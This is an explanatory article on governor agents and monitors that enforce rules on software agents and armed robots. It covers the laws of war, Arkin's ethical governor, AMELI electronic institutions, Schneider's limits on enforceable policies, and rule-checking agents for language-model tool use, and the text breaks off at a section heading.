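# Governor agents and the first constraint-based proposals for armed robots

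## Obligations, prohibitions and the law that binds armed robots

A governor agent is a computer program that sits between another agent and its surroundings and makes that agent keep its obligations and respect its prohibitions. Computer scientists developed the idea in the early 2000s for software markets, in which programs trade and make agreements on behalf of their owners. Starting in 2007, Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed a comparable device for armed robots. His "ethical governor" blocks a robot's lethal action unless constraints drawn from the laws of war and from military orders allow it. The laws of war, also called international humanitarian law, are the international rules on conduct in armed conflict.

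### Agents and norms

An agent, as computer scientists use the word, is a program or robot that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a task. A program that decides when to raise its offer in an online auction and when to drop out is an agent, while a pocket calculator is not. The word implies neither consciousness nor free will. In *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a study for the US Navy's Office of Naval Research, Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008) treat robots as agents because robots can act in the world. They distinguish this from moral agency, the ability to make moral judgments and act on them, which in their view only some robots might ever attain.

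A norm is a rule about what an agent must, may or must not do. An obligation requires an action, such as returning a library book by its due date. A prohibition forbids an action, such as writing in the book. A permission allows an action without requiring it, such as renewing the loan.

Deontic logic is the branch of logic that relates obligation, prohibition and permission to one another. If O(a) means that action a is obligatory, then in the standard system a prohibition on a is an obligation not to do it, O(¬a), and a permission to do a is the absence of that prohibition, ¬O(¬a). Engineers can put such rules into a machine as constraints, which are logical conditions that the machine can evaluate. In a chapter for a collection from the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA, 2017), Arkin calls prohibitions negative constraints and obligations positive ones.

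An agent that does nothing breaks no prohibition, but it will eventually break an obligation. A device that can only block actions is therefore enough to enforce prohibitions. Enforcing obligations requires a device that can also prompt the agent or act in its place.

The word "responsibility" also needs care, because it has two meanings that are easily confused. A lifeguard is responsible for watching the pool in the sense of having a duty to do it. If a swimmer drowns while the lifeguard is asleep, the lifeguard is responsible for the death in the sense of being answerable for it, which means that others may demand an explanation and impose blame or punishment. A smoke alarm performs the duty of warning the household, but it is not answerable if it fails. People instead turn to the manufacturer, or to the landlord who never changed the battery. In the same way, an engineer may give a robot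 a duty without making the robot answerable for anything.

### The rules as written

The main written source of law on the conduct of hostilities is the first Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions (Additional Protocol I). A diplomatic conference adopted it on 8 June 1977, and it came into force on 7 December 1978. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that initiated the Geneva Conventions, publishes the official text. Protocol I bound 169 states in April 2010, according to the ICRC's *Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (2010), and 175 by June 2025, according to the encyclopedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*.

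The United States signed Protocol I in December 1977 but never ratified it, which matters here because the US Army paid for Arkin's work. American forces are still bound by rules on the conduct of hostilities. According to the ICRC's online casebook, these rules also exist as customary law, which grows out of the settled practice of states and generally binds them whether or not they have joined a treaty. The customary rules also cover civil wars, whereas Protocol I deals with international conflicts.

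The first principle is distinction, which Arkin's papers call "discrimination". Article 48 requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants, and between civilian objects and military objectives, and to direct operations only against military objectives. Under Article 51(3), civilians are protected except while they take a direct part in hostilities. Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A bridge may therefore be a military objective on the day an armoured column needs it and a civilian object a week later.

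Article 50(1) of the Protocol requires an attacker to treat a person whose status is in doubt as a civilian. Under Article 52(3), an attacker in doubt must presume that the enemy is not using houses, schools, places of worship and other normally civilian places for military action. For a robot, these presumptions amount to a default of not firing.

An attack on a military objective that satisfies distinction must also satisfy the rule of proportionality in Articles 51(5)(b) and 57(2)(a)(iii), which forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Both harm and advantage are judged by what an attacker could expect at the time of the decision, so an attack does not become disproportionate because it turns out worse than anyone could have foreseen. The articles give no figure,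 ratio or unit for comparing lives with military advantage, which is one reason the legal terms are hard to turn into conditions a machine can check.

Article 57 then lists precautions in attack. Most of these are obligations rather than prohibitions, and several fall on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Such people must:

- do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective and has no special protection;
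- choose weapons and methods so as to avoid, or at least minimise, incidental harm to civilians;
- refrain from launching an attack that would breach proportionality.

Whoever is conducting the attack must also cancel or suspend it if the target proves not to be a military one or if the expected civilian harm becomes excessive (Article 57(2)(b)). The attacker must give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it, and, when several objectives offer a similar advantage, must choose the one that endangers civilians least. According to an ICRC report on an expert meeting, incidental civilian harm is lawful only if the attacker both took all feasible precautions and did not expect the harm to be excessive. A robot that applied the proportionality test correctly, weighing harm against advantage, would therefore still break the law if it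 skipped the verification. The aid organisation Diakonia notes that the precautions are also customary law.

Article 41 forbids attacks on anyone who is *hors de combat*, French for "out of the fight". This covers anyone who is in the enemy's power, clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or is incapable of self-defence because of wounds or sickness. The protection lasts only while the person abstains from hostile acts and does not try to escape. It extends to people whom the attacker "should" recognise as hors de combat in the circumstances, so an attacker who fails to notice raised hands is not automatically excused. Article 10 requires the parties to respect and protect the wounded and sick on every side, and to give them medical care as far as practicable.

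Article 12 protects hospitals and other medical units from attack. Under Article 13, a civilian hospital loses this protection only if someone uses it to commit acts harmful to the enemy outside its humanitarian function, and only after a warning has gone unheeded. The presence of wounded soldiers, sentries or light weapons that staff carry for their own defence does not count as a harmful act, though a camera might well pick up all of these. Article 53 forbids acts of hostility against historic monuments, works of art and places of worship that form part of the cultural or spiritual heritage of peoples. A village church of no special renown may fall outside Article 53, but the ordinary rules on civilian objects still apply to it.

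Two further articles concern the institutions that develop, acquire and control weapons. Article 36 obliges a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. An armed robot would need this review before being used in combat. Article 43 requires a party's armed forces to be under a command "responsible to that Party for the conduct of its subordinates". Here "responsible" means answerable, whereas Article 57 imposes duties.

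These articles limit attacks and require people to check, warn, spare and care, but none of them requires anyone to fire. The order to attack has to come from a commander.

### Rules of engagement

Commanders give much of this direction through rules of engagement, a force's own orders on when and how its members may use force in a given mission. These orders cannot authorise anything the laws of war forbid, but they can be much stricter. A commander might ban all fire within 500 metres of a mosque, or require headquarters to approve every air strike, even if a particular strike would be lawful without that approval. The reasons can be political as much as humanitarian. Rules of engagement also change between operations, and sometimes during one, while the treaty text stays the same.

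A robot would therefore need two sets of rules, a stable one that applies in every conflict and another that its operators load for the mission and can replace. Lin and colleagues count a violation of either as unlawful behaviour. This simplifies the engineering, because the machine should refrain in both cases, but the two violations can differ in law. A soldier who breaks an order stricter than the law has committed a disciplinary offence, but not necessarily a war crime.

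Rules of engagement can also impose obligations. Arkin's scheme, as he summarises it in the UNODA collection, permits an attack only if no prohibition applies and there is an obligation that derives from a human commander.

### How a robot gets from seeing to acting

Lin and colleagues use a working definition of a robot as a powered machine that senses, thinks and acts. Engineers build these three functions as successive steps in a chain.

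Perception turns readings from cameras, radar and other sensors into a description of the surroundings, such as "truck, 400 metres ahead, moving north". The control software then uses that description and the robot's task to choose an action. The actuators, which are the parts that have a physical effect, carry out that action. They include motors, wheels, the control surfaces of an aircraft and, on an armed robot, the mechanism that aims and releases a weapon.

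Designers have two broad ways to build the middle step. A reactive controller links what the robot perceives directly to a response. It is fast and needs little or no stored knowledge of the world, but it cannot look ahead. A deliberative controller keeps a model of the world, such as a map, and compares possible plans before choosing one. This lets it look ahead, but planning takes time, and a plan may be out of date before it is finished. A hybrid deliberative/reactive architecture uses a slower planning layer to set the route and goals, and a fast reactive layer to handle obstacles as they appear. Arkin designed his ethical controls for robots with this hybrid architecture.

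At the decision stage of the chain, a designer could build the norms into the choice of action, so that the controller never proposes a forbidden act. Another option is to leave the controller as it is and check its output before it reaches the actuators, as the ethical governor does. A check at that point can stop an action whatever reasoning produced it, but it depends on the same perception as the rest of the robot. If the sensors have labelled an ambulance as a troop carrier, a governor without other information will apply its rules correctly but treat the ambulance as a troop carrier.

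### Autonomous weapons, and who was firing in 2009

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Arkin's chapter for UNODA uses a similar definition, the ability to attack "without human initiation nor confirmation" in both the choice of target and the command to attack. He distinguishes this from autonomy in the philosophical sense, which involves free will. Roboticists mean only that people have delegated certain decisions to a machine they programmed beforehand, and a commander must still assign its mission.

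The boundary between armed robots and existing weapons is unclear. Arkin points to close-in weapon systems (automatic guns that defend ships against incoming missiles), cruise missiles and even mines as devices that sense their surroundings and apply lethal force without direct supervision. Most of the argument about armed robots concerns more ambitious machines that would pick out human targets where civilians are also present.

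No such machine was in service when Arkin began. *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment (ARO)*, the project page of his Mobile Robot Lab at Georgia Tech, describes the goal as "an artificial conscience" for a robot. The US Army Research Office, the ARO of the title, funded the work. In his final report to that office, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment*, dated 24 September 2009, Arkin (2009) calls it a three-year project. The report's cover form gives the period as July to November 2006, but the text describes work from 2007, 2008 and 2009, so those dates cannot cover the whole project, and July 2006 is probably the start. The staffing tables list only three graduate students at half time, one undergraduate at 38 per cent and Arkin himself at 10 per cent.

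The project's technical aim was to embed an ethical code in a robot's controller so that the robot would stay within the laws of war and the rules of engagement. Arkin set out the design in a 2007 technical report and in conference papers such as *Governing lethal behavior* (Arkin, 2008). A prototype governor ran in simulation in 2009.

The other aim was to find out what people thought of lethal robots, so Arkin and his student Lilia Moshkina ran an online survey that closed in October 2007. Most respondents said that standards such as the laws of war and rules of engagement apply to soldiers (84 per cent) and to robots (72 per cent), and 66 per cent wanted robots held to a higher standard than soldiers. Fifty-six per cent found it unacceptable for an autonomous robot to take human life. These figures are weak evidence of general public opinion because the typical respondent was an American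 or Western European man in his twenties or thirties with a positive attitude to technology.

Meanwhile, military demand for robots was growing. Lin and colleagues cite news reports that the United States had sent more than 5,000 robots to Iraq and Afghanistan, where they had neutralised some 10,000 improvised bombs by 2007. Congress wanted one-third of deep-strike aircraft to be unmanned by 2010 and one-third of ground combat vehicles by 2015. In December 2008, most, if not all, of the robots in use or under development were "semi-autonomous at best". The Predator drone could do some of its own navigation, but a human operator decided when it fired.

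Arkin was thus writing rules for a decision that machines did not yet make. In his 2007 technical report, he called his first steps "very preliminary and subject to major revision", in a passage that the security writer Schneier reproduced in *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*.

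## Governor agents: software that keeps another agent to its duties

Two early designs from the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute at Bellaterra, outside Barcelona, worked out the idea of governor agents in full. *AMELI* (2004), by Esteva, Rosell and colleagues, presented a software platform on which programs written by strangers can meet, bid and make agreements. *A Distributed Architecture for Norm-Aware Agent Societies* (2005), by García-Camino, Rodríguez-Aguilar and colleagues, gave such a platform an explicit record of what each program must and must not do. In both designs, every visiting program has its own governor, which passes on the messages the rules allow and blocks the rest. The 2005 paper likens governors to "chaperons".

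### Markets of unknown programs

Earlier research on multi-agent systems had mostly assumed that agents behave well. Esteva and colleagues considered this assumption untenable for an open system, which anybody's agent may join. The operator of an open market does not know in advance which programs will join, who wrote them or in what programming language, and each program serves its owner's interests. A program may bid for goods that its owner does not intend to pay for, or a bug may cause it to send a bid in the middle of somebody else's payment.

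Esteva and colleagues proposed the electronic institution, a software counterpart to the auction houses and exchanges of human markets. It consists of a written specification of who may say what to whom, and when, together with software called AMELI that applies the specification while the market is running. AMELI can run any institution whose specification it loads, so an operator can change the rules by loading a different file.

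The operator cannot rewrite the visitors' programs and usually cannot read them, but it does control the communication channels. AMELI therefore requires only that a visiting agent be able to open a connection to its governor, which is the agent's only link to the market. Behind the governors, out of the visitors' reach, AMELI runs one program that admits agents to the institution, one for each activity in progress, and one for each passage from one activity to the next.

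If visitors could message one another directly inside the market, two of them could agree on a sale that no governor had seen, and the institution's list of debts would be wrong. Their owners can still make a private deal by telephone, which the institution cannot control.

### How a message gets through

The specification divides the market's business into scenes. A scene is a self-contained conversation with a purpose, such as registering, trading or paying. The designers draw each scene as a graph whose nodes are the conversation's possible states. An arrow between two states carries either a template for the message that moves the conversation along or a time limit, after which the scene moves on if no valid message has arrived. A template might be an offer from a seller to a buyer, with the item and the price left blank. The designers can also set conditions on the values that fill the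 blanks.

To send a message in AMELI, an agent passes it to its governor, which forwards it to the scene manager, the program that runs the scene. The scene manager checks whether the message fits one of the arrows leading out of the current state and whether its values meet the conditions. If they do, the manager sends the message to the addressees' governors, which pass it to their agents, and the scene moves to its next state. Otherwise the manager blocks the message and the sender receives a failure notice. In Esteva and colleagues' demonstration auction, a buyer called BIGWire tries to bid for 0 units at 18 euros. The scene manager rejects the bid because it breaks a condition in the specification, and BIGWire's governor reports the failure.

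These checks deal with one message at a time. An obligation connects messages that may lie far apart and in different scenes, so AMELI writes a norm as a condition on the history of the conversation. Reduced to one message of each kind, the form is:

done(s₁, m₁) ∧ e ∧ ¬done(s₂, m₂) → obl

Here done(s₁, m₁) means that message m₁ has gone out in scene s₁, e is a test on the values in the message, and obl is the resulting obligation. For example, a buyer who has accepted an offer (m₁) in the trading scene but has not yet paid (m₂) in the payment scene is obliged to pay.

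The governor splits each norm into an activation rule and a fulfilment rule. When the agent accepts an offer, the activation rule adds the obligation to the agent's list of pending obligations and creates a fulfilment rule with this buyer's actual price and seller filled in. When the agent sends the matching payment message, the fulfilment rule removes the obligation from the list and then deletes itself. The governor keeps only the activation rules permanently. An agent can ask its governor for its pending obligations, and the governor notifies it whenever one begins or ends.

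García-Camino and colleagues put the record in a store that all the governors can read and write. It contains the messages sent so far, each with its scene, state and time, and the obligations, permissions and prohibitions now in force. A separate program, the institutional agent, updates this record at regular intervals by applying every rule whose conditions match what the record contains. The governor then settles the next message in three steps:

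1. It lists the messages that the protocol allows in the current state and removes any that a prohibition covers.
2. If some of the remaining messages are obligatory, it keeps only those. If none are, it keeps the whole list.
3. The governed agent chooses from what is left and fills in the blanks, within the limits in the record.

In the third step, the visitor still makes the commercial decisions. The designers generate the governor's code from the protocol, so the governor follows the protocol by construction, but it has no basis for choosing between lawful offers.

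The list in the first step matters as much as the removals. García-Camino and colleagues criticise a rival design that permits whatever no rule forbids, because it would allow a new and risky action. In their own design, an agent cannot send a message unless someone has drawn an arrow for it.

### The sale of a car

The 2005 paper illustrates its record with the sale of a car. In a trading scene called the agora, a seller offers the car for 1,200 at time 10, and a buyer accepts at time 13. The record gives the buyer's credit as 3,000, which is more than enough. The rule for sales, with the agents' names and roles left out, is:

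offer(Item, Price) at T₁ ∧ buy(Item, Price) at T₂ ∧ T₂ > T₁ ⟶ add the obligation pay(Price) at T₃, with T₃ > T₂

The Item and Price must be the same in both messages, so a buyer who replied to the offer with an acceptance at 900 would trigger nothing. In this sale the values match, and the institutional agent adds an obligation for the buyer to pay the seller in the payment scene. The record sets both the minimum and maximum payment at 1,200 and requires payment after time 13.

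The record also prohibits the buyer from asking the administrator of the payment scene for permission to leave. The protocol has to include this request because agents that have paid must be able to leave, and only the prohibition stops this buyer from making it. The sales rule creates only the obligation to pay, so other rules have to add the prohibition and lift it once the money has arrived.

Suppose the buyer's program now tries to leave. The governor has already taken the request off the list, so the administrator never receives it. When the scene reaches the state in which payment is due, the second step removes everything except the payment message. The amount and the recipient are fixed, so the buyer's program can decide only whether to send the message.

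### Does the governor make the buyer pay?

García-Camino and colleagues write that governors "ensure that external agents fulfil all their social duties". This is true of prohibitions if the agent can send messages only through its governor. But a governor can't ensure that a buyer pays its debt, because a buyer that sends nothing gives it no payment to pass on. The buyer program may have crashed, or its owner may have found a cheaper car and switched it off. AMELI has the same gap. Its governor lists the debt as pending and notifies the agent, but Esteva and colleagues describe no step that forces a payment.

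The terms of the sale make matters worse because they set an earliest time for payment but no deadline. The buyer can still pay at time 50 or time 5,000, so it never definitely breaks its obligation. A buyer that never answered would apparently also hold up the record for the whole market. In the code that García-Camino and colleagues print, a governor raises a flag before it consults its agent and lowers the flag after the message has been sent, and the institutional agent waits for all flags to come down before it updates the record. The printed code sets no time limit on the consultation, though a programmer could add one.

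The underlying difficulty exists in any implementation. Schneider, a computer scientist at Cornell University, had already stated it precisely in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000). He considered all mechanisms that follow a program step by step and halt it when its next step would break a policy, and asked which policies they can enforce. This class includes firewalls and most of the checks in an operating system.

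Let σ be an execution, meaning the whole sequence of steps that a program takes, which may be infinite. Let P(σ) mean that σ complies with the policy. Schneider derives three conditions that a policy must meet:

- The policy judges each execution by itself, without comparing it with other executions that might have happened.
- If a finite execution τ breaks the policy, no continuation repairs it: ¬P(τ) ⇒ ¬P(τσ) for every σ. A monitor cannot see the future, and the program might stop straight after τ, so the monitor cannot let a violation stand in the hope that later steps will put it right.
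- Every violation shows up after some finite number of steps i: if ¬P(σ), then ¬P(σ[..i]) for some i, where σ[..i] is the first i steps of σ.

Policies that meet all three conditions are called safety properties. They require that some bad thing never happens. Schneider proves that a monitor of this class can enforce only safety properties.

The ban on leaving with a debt passes the test because the forbidden step is recognisable as soon as the buyer attempts it, and nothing the buyer does later would undo it. The rule that a buyer must eventually pay fails the second condition. An execution that stops after the offer and the acceptance breaks the rule, but adding a payment repairs it. Halting the program at that point would defeat the rule's purpose, since a halted buyer will not pay.

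Schneider gives almost the same example with the parties reversed. Once a customer has paid, his policy allows the service provider to do only one thing, which is to serve that customer. A monitor can enforce this policy, but the provider can still stop altogether and keep the money. The stronger policy, under which payment guarantees service, is not a safety property.

Adding a deadline to a duty makes it a safety property, but a monitor still cannot enforce it. If payment is due by time 60, non-payment at time 61 is a definite violation, and the monitor has no way to prevent it. Schneider gives the example of a policy that nobody may be denied a resource for more than a set number of seconds. The monitor can stop the program, but the seconds keep passing. If the policy counts the program's steps instead, the monitor can enforce it by freezing the program just before the limit, although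 the person waiting still does not get the resource.

A designer could use one of AMELI's time limits to cancel the sale at time 60. Cancelling frees the seller to find another buyer, which may be all the seller needs, but it does not collect the 1,200.

### Monitors that can do more than block

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), examined what a monitor gains if it can also edit a program's actions. Their monitor receives the program's intended actions one at a time, and can suppress an action before it takes effect or insert one that the program did not request. They require that the monitor's output comply with the policy, and that the monitor leave the program's behaviour unchanged if it was already complying.

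Such a monitor can hold actions back while the program continues as though they had taken effect, then release them once the whole sequence complies. Databases handle transactions in a similar way. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of a rule that a program which does anything must eventually carry out an audit. A monitor that can only halt the program cannot enforce this rule, for the same reason that it cannot enforce payment. An editing monitor can, by withholding every action until the audit occurs. If the audit never occurs, none of the actions take effect, and the rule is satisfied because the program has done nothing.

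In the car sale, the governor holds the buyer's acceptance until the payment arrives, then releases both together. If the buyer stops responding, no sale has taken place, so the buyer owes nothing and the seller still has the car, though the seller may have wasted time and turned away other customers. The method turns the obligation to pay into a prohibition on completing a sale without payment, which a governor can enforce.

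The method depends on reaching moments when everything is settled. It works for policies that Ligatti and colleagues call renewal properties, under which an infinite execution complies exactly when it passes through infinitely many points at which the execution so far complies. Their counterexample is a program that opens and closes resources in an overlapping pattern, opening 1 and 2, closing 1, opening 3, closing 2, and so on. The program eventually closes every resource, but at least one is always open. Similarly, a trader might always take on a new debt before settling the last one. A monitor that must preserve the order of the trader's actions and waits for a moment without debts will wait forever, even though the trader pays every bill.

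The governor could instead insert the missing payment. It has the amount and the recipient, so it could easily compose the message, but it might not be able to move the money. Ligatti and colleagues point out that some actions require secret keys that the monitor does not have, and if a governor with no authority over the buyer's account sends "pay 1,200", no money is transferred. If the institution held the buyer's 3,000 as a deposit, its software could transfer 1,200 as soon as the buyer accepted, but the owner would have to trust the institution with the money before entering the market.

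Holding actions back also has limits. A monitor cannot pretend to send an email and then let the program continue with the reply, because no reply will come until the email is sent. For the same reason, it cannot quietly delay an action whose effect depends on when it happens. Arkin's ethical governor stops a forbidden shot by blocking it, but blocking alone cannot produce the warnings that Article 57 requires.

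Even for prohibitions, Schneider's positive results rest on assumptions about how engineers build the system. The monitor must receive every relevant step, and the monitored program must be unable to alter the monitor. The policy's terms must also cover every way of doing the forbidden thing. A ban on sending messages after reading a file can fail if its definition of "send" misses one of the ways a program can send, and a large program may have several, some of them obscure. Giving each agent a single channel and running the governor as a separate program, as AMELI does, makes the first two assumptions easier to satisfy. But a market's governor checks only messages, so a seller's report that a car has been delivered may pass even if the car has no engine.

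### Law-governed interaction

The Bellaterra designs are partly centralised. In AMELI, one manager checks all the messages in a scene, and in the 2005 design the governors must stop writing while the institutional agent updates the record. Naftaly Minsky, a computer scientist at Rutgers University, developed a decentralised alternative called law-governed interaction, in which the "law" is an explicit set of rules for the messages that agents exchange.

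Minsky and Ungureanu's *Law-Governed Interaction* (2000) starts from the observation that organisations were no longer building large computer systems to a single overall design. They were joining up parts that different organisations had designed and now managed, often with little knowledge of one another. These parts need to coordinate, but their behaviour is hard to control. The operator of an open market faces the same problem, except that participants may also be trying to cheat.

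Conventional access control decides who may use which resource. In *Decentralized Regulation of Distributed Systems*, Minsky (2007) claims that his model goes well beyond this. It supports many rules that depend on what has already happened, such as a ban on leaving before paying, and it still works for large systems because no central point has to handle all the traffic. The enforcement software, Moses, is not tied to any particular type of policy, so people can write new rules without rebuilding it.

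Minsky (2014), in *Bracing Heterogeneous Distributed Systems via Built-in Frameworks*, extended the approach to a whole system, using a framework that controls messages between the components, and between the components and the outside world, without reference to the components' code. The owner of a component can therefore rewrite it without weakening the controls on its messages. But because the framework does not examine the code, it cannot distinguish a malicious message from an honest one if both comply with the rules.

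### Preventing violations or punishing them

A governor is only one way of holding an agent to a rule. In the car sale, the market could instead run a monitor that would only report, letting the buyer leave without paying and alerting the seller, who would then have to act. An authority with the power to punish would also let the buyer leave, then fine the buyer or exclude it from future sales. The buyer's programmer could also build the rule into the buyer, so that it never tries to leave without paying.

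Building rules into the agents is attractive where one organisation writes all the agents, but in an open market it requires the operator to trust every owner. It also makes the rules hard to change, because updating a norm could mean modifying all the agents at the same time (Charpenay, Baldoni and colleagues, 2023, *Governing Agents on the Web*).

Charpenay and colleagues compare preventing violations with punishing them, using Carrel, a design for a system through which hospitals in Spain would find donated organs for their patients. In the original version, which used the same specification language as AMELI, governor agents prevented the hospitals' agents from breaking the rules. In Charpenay and colleagues' version, agents may choose to violate a norm and face the consequences. For example, a hospital must not accept an organ if it has already been offered a better match. If it does,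 the institution may reject its later requests.

A governor that has all the offers could block the acceptance of the worse match, but Charpenay and colleagues point out that blocking would not stop a hospital from giving false information to improve its chances. Each of the hospital's messages would comply with the protocol, so the governor would pass them all. Someone might later discover the lie by comparing the messages with the patient's medical records, but by then only a sanction would be possible.

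Sanctions also leave room for circumstances that nobody foresaw when writing the rules. Singh (2022), in *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*, argues that in complex settings nobody can write constraints that are both inflexible and effective, so agents must govern one another. Singh offers this argument as motivation for further research, not as an experimental result. The argument is more persuasive for a dispute over what counts as the better match than for a bid for 0 units, which no unforeseen circumstance is likely to justify.

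Punishment also has weaknesses. It comes after the harm, and a surgeon cannot take back a transplanted organ to give it to a better-matched patient. It works only if somebody detects the violation and identifies the violator, and exclusion has little effect on an agent that can return to the market under a new name. In the organ system, barring a hospital from making requests would also harm patients who did nothing wrong. Prevention is better when software can recognise the forbidden act in advance and nobody can reverse it. But a governor may be unable to recognise a violation that consists of a falsehood or depends on judgment.

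A system can combine blocking with punishment. Charpenay and colleagues describe a server that issues a certificate for every decision a hospital makes and keeps a history of those decisions. The server can punish a hospital for an earlier violation by refusing to certify its next acceptance, which also blocks that acceptance. They also consider a proxy, a program that all messages pass through, which puts it in a similar position to a governor. The proxy could change a misbehaving hospital's acceptance into a rejection before it reaches the donor hospital. The misbehaving hospital would learn of its punishment from the donor hospital's reply, which would acknowledge a rejection it never sent. Participants would have to trust a program that can alter their messages more than one that can only block them.

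Governors' records are also useful for punishment. García-Camino and colleagues suggest using the history of messages and obligations to audit agents and judge their reputations. They also envisage agents asking their governors why they had an obligation at a particular time, or what would happen if they did not meet it. The governor cannot make a silent buyer pay 1,200, but the record would show who failed to pay, and other traders could take that into account.

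### Rule-checking agents for language models

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, can act as agents if developers connect them to tools such as email, databases or payment services. The model produces a request to use a tool, and ordinary software carries it out. A governor fits between the two, and researchers in 2025 and 2026 placed rule-checking agents there. These agents compare the proposed action with a set of rules and allow it, refuse it or refer it to a person.

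It makes sense for the operator of such an agent to check its output, as it does for the operator of an open market, but for a different reason. The market's operator does not know who wrote the visiting programs. A company may know exactly which language model it is using and still be unable to predict the model's behaviour from the code, because that behaviour comes from training.

A language model's actions are harder to check than AMELI's messages, which follow fixed templates that a program can match mechanically. The actions often contain free text, and a rule such as "do not disclose confidential information" has no template. One approach is to translate the rules into precise conditions that a conventional program can evaluate. The program gives the same answer every time, and engineers can apply formal verification (mathematical proof that software meets its specification), but the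 conditions cover only the cases that someone thought to include. Another approach is to give the rules to a second language model, which can apply a loosely worded rule to a case that nobody listed but can also get an easy case wrong.

Schneider's limit applies to either approach. A checking agent that can only refuse actions can stop a customer's file from going to a stranger, but it can't help if the governed agent fails to tell a customer about a delay. In that case, the checking agent needs the authority to send the notice itself or a way to alert somebody who will.

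## Arkin's ethical governor: how constraints decide whether a robot may fire

Arkin's ethical governor checks only the use of lethal force. When an armed robot's control software proposes a shot, the governor tests it against a stored list of constraints, then either passes the command to the weapon or blocks it. *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) presented the design and a prototype that ran on a simulated aircraft.

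The governor was one of four additions to a robot's control system that Arkin recommended in his 2007 technical report. He also proposed building the constraints into the controller's behaviours, so that it would seldom propose a forbidden shot. A mechanism modelled on guilt would restrict the robot after it had acted wrongly, and a responsibility advisor would advise operators of their responsibility before a mission. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009) presented a prototype of the advisor in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*. Three conference papers followed the technical report in 2008. According to Arkin's final report to the Army, they dealt in turn with the philosophy, the mathematical formalism, and the requirements for representing the rules and building the architecture.

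### Between the controller and the weapon

The ethical governor is named after the governor that James Watt fitted to steam engines in the eighteenth century. Two heavy balls on hinged arms spin with the engine. If the engine runs too fast, the balls swing outwards and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. If the engine slows down, the balls drop and the valve opens again. Arkin and colleagues compare the reactive part of a robot's controller to an engine that produces behaviour, and a governor can keep that behaviour within ethical limits set beforehand.

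The ethical governor resembles Watt's governor more in purpose than in mechanism. Watt's governor continuously corrects the engine's speed, up or down, whereas the ethical governor evaluates a single proposed action and permits or blocks it. A later medical version, which Arkin describes in his chapter for UNODA, works more like Watt's device. It is for a small humanoid robot that accompanies people with early-stage Parkinson's disease and their caregivers. When the relationship between patient and caregiver begins to leave acceptable bounds, the robot intervenes to help restore it, following rules from occupational therapy manuals.

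On an armed robot, the governor sits between the controller and the actuators. Arkin and colleagues call it a "bolt-on component" and an intentional bottleneck that requires a second check before the robot uses lethal force. They consider it part of the deliberative system in principle, because it evaluates responses, but keep it separate because it needs little interaction with the planning software. An engineer could therefore add it to a purely reactive robot, which has no planner.

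The formal statement of its task is short. Let P be the set of all responses the robot can make, and let ρ be the response that the controller proposes in the current situation. Some lethal responses are ethical and others are not, which gives two sets, P_ethical and P_unethical. No response from P_unethical may reach the actuators. If G(ρ) stands for what the governor sends on, then:

- G(ρ) = ρ, if ρ is non-lethal or belongs to P_ethical;
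- G(ρ) = ∅, if ρ belongs to P_unethical.

The symbol ∅ is the null response, meaning the robot does not fire. The design treats ∅ as permissible in every situation, so the governor always has a permissible output. This would not be true if the constraints sometimes required the robot to fire, for example to protect villagers from an imminent attack.

The ethical governor removes one command and leaves the robot running, whereas Schneider's monitors halt a program when it is about to break a policy. The governor therefore belongs with the editing monitors that Ligatti and colleagues described. In the prototype, the aircraft resumes its mission after the command is removed. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, a later account by Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, also allows the governor to replace the forbidden response with an acceptable alternative, though in its simulated example the governor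 only suppresses the response.

When the governor blocks a shot, it sends the deliberative system the constraint responsible, so that the robot can revise its tactics or whole mission plan. It also alerts the operator.

### The constraint record

The governor does not work with the text of the Geneva Conventions. People must first rewrite each rule as a record with a fixed set of fields. Arkin and colleagues print one of these records, which covers cultural property:

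| Field | Purpose | Entry for cultural property |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Marks the rule as a prohibition of lethal force or an obligation to use it | Prohibition |
| Origin | Gives the source of the rule | Laws of war |
| Active | Switches the rule on or off for the mission | Active |
| Brief description | Names the rule for a human reader | Cultural Proximity Prohibition |
| Full description | Gives the wording of the law or order | A ban on attacking cultural property, including buildings dedicated to religion, art and science |
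| Classification | Groups rules so that the software can apply them class by class | Not shown |
| Logical form | States when the rule applies | TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark |

The classes are military necessity, proportionality, discrimination, double intention and "other". They affect only the order in which the software processes the rules.

The governor bases its decision on the type, the active flag and the logical form. The origin and the two descriptions don't affect the decision, but they give an operator who asks why the robot held its fire an answer in English. A mistake in the logical form therefore changes what the robot does even if the description reproduces the treaty's wording exactly. In this record the two differ, since the description protects the landmark and the logical form protects an area around it.

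The active flag lets planners pick the rules for a mission from a larger existing set, and it lets an operator override a constraint by switching it off.

The records are in two databases. Long-term memory holds the laws of war and standing rules of engagement, which apply on every mission. Changing it requires "special two-key permission", presumably so that no one can do it alone. Short-term memory holds the rules of engagement for the current mission, which operators can replace when they receive new orders.

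The long-term memory database contains only prohibitions, while the short-term one contains both prohibitions and obligations. This matches the treaty text, in which no article requires anyone to fire. A robot with the laws of war in memory but no mission orders would have no reason to attack.

The type field has only two values, both of which concern lethal force, so an "obligation" in this design always means an obligation to engage a target. Article 57's duties to verify targets and warn civilians are obligations too, but an engineer cannot enter them as records of this type and would have to put them elsewhere in the robot's software. The governor's own procedure includes one non-lethal duty, to report a surrendered or wounded enemy to friendly forces.

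### From sensor readings to logical statements

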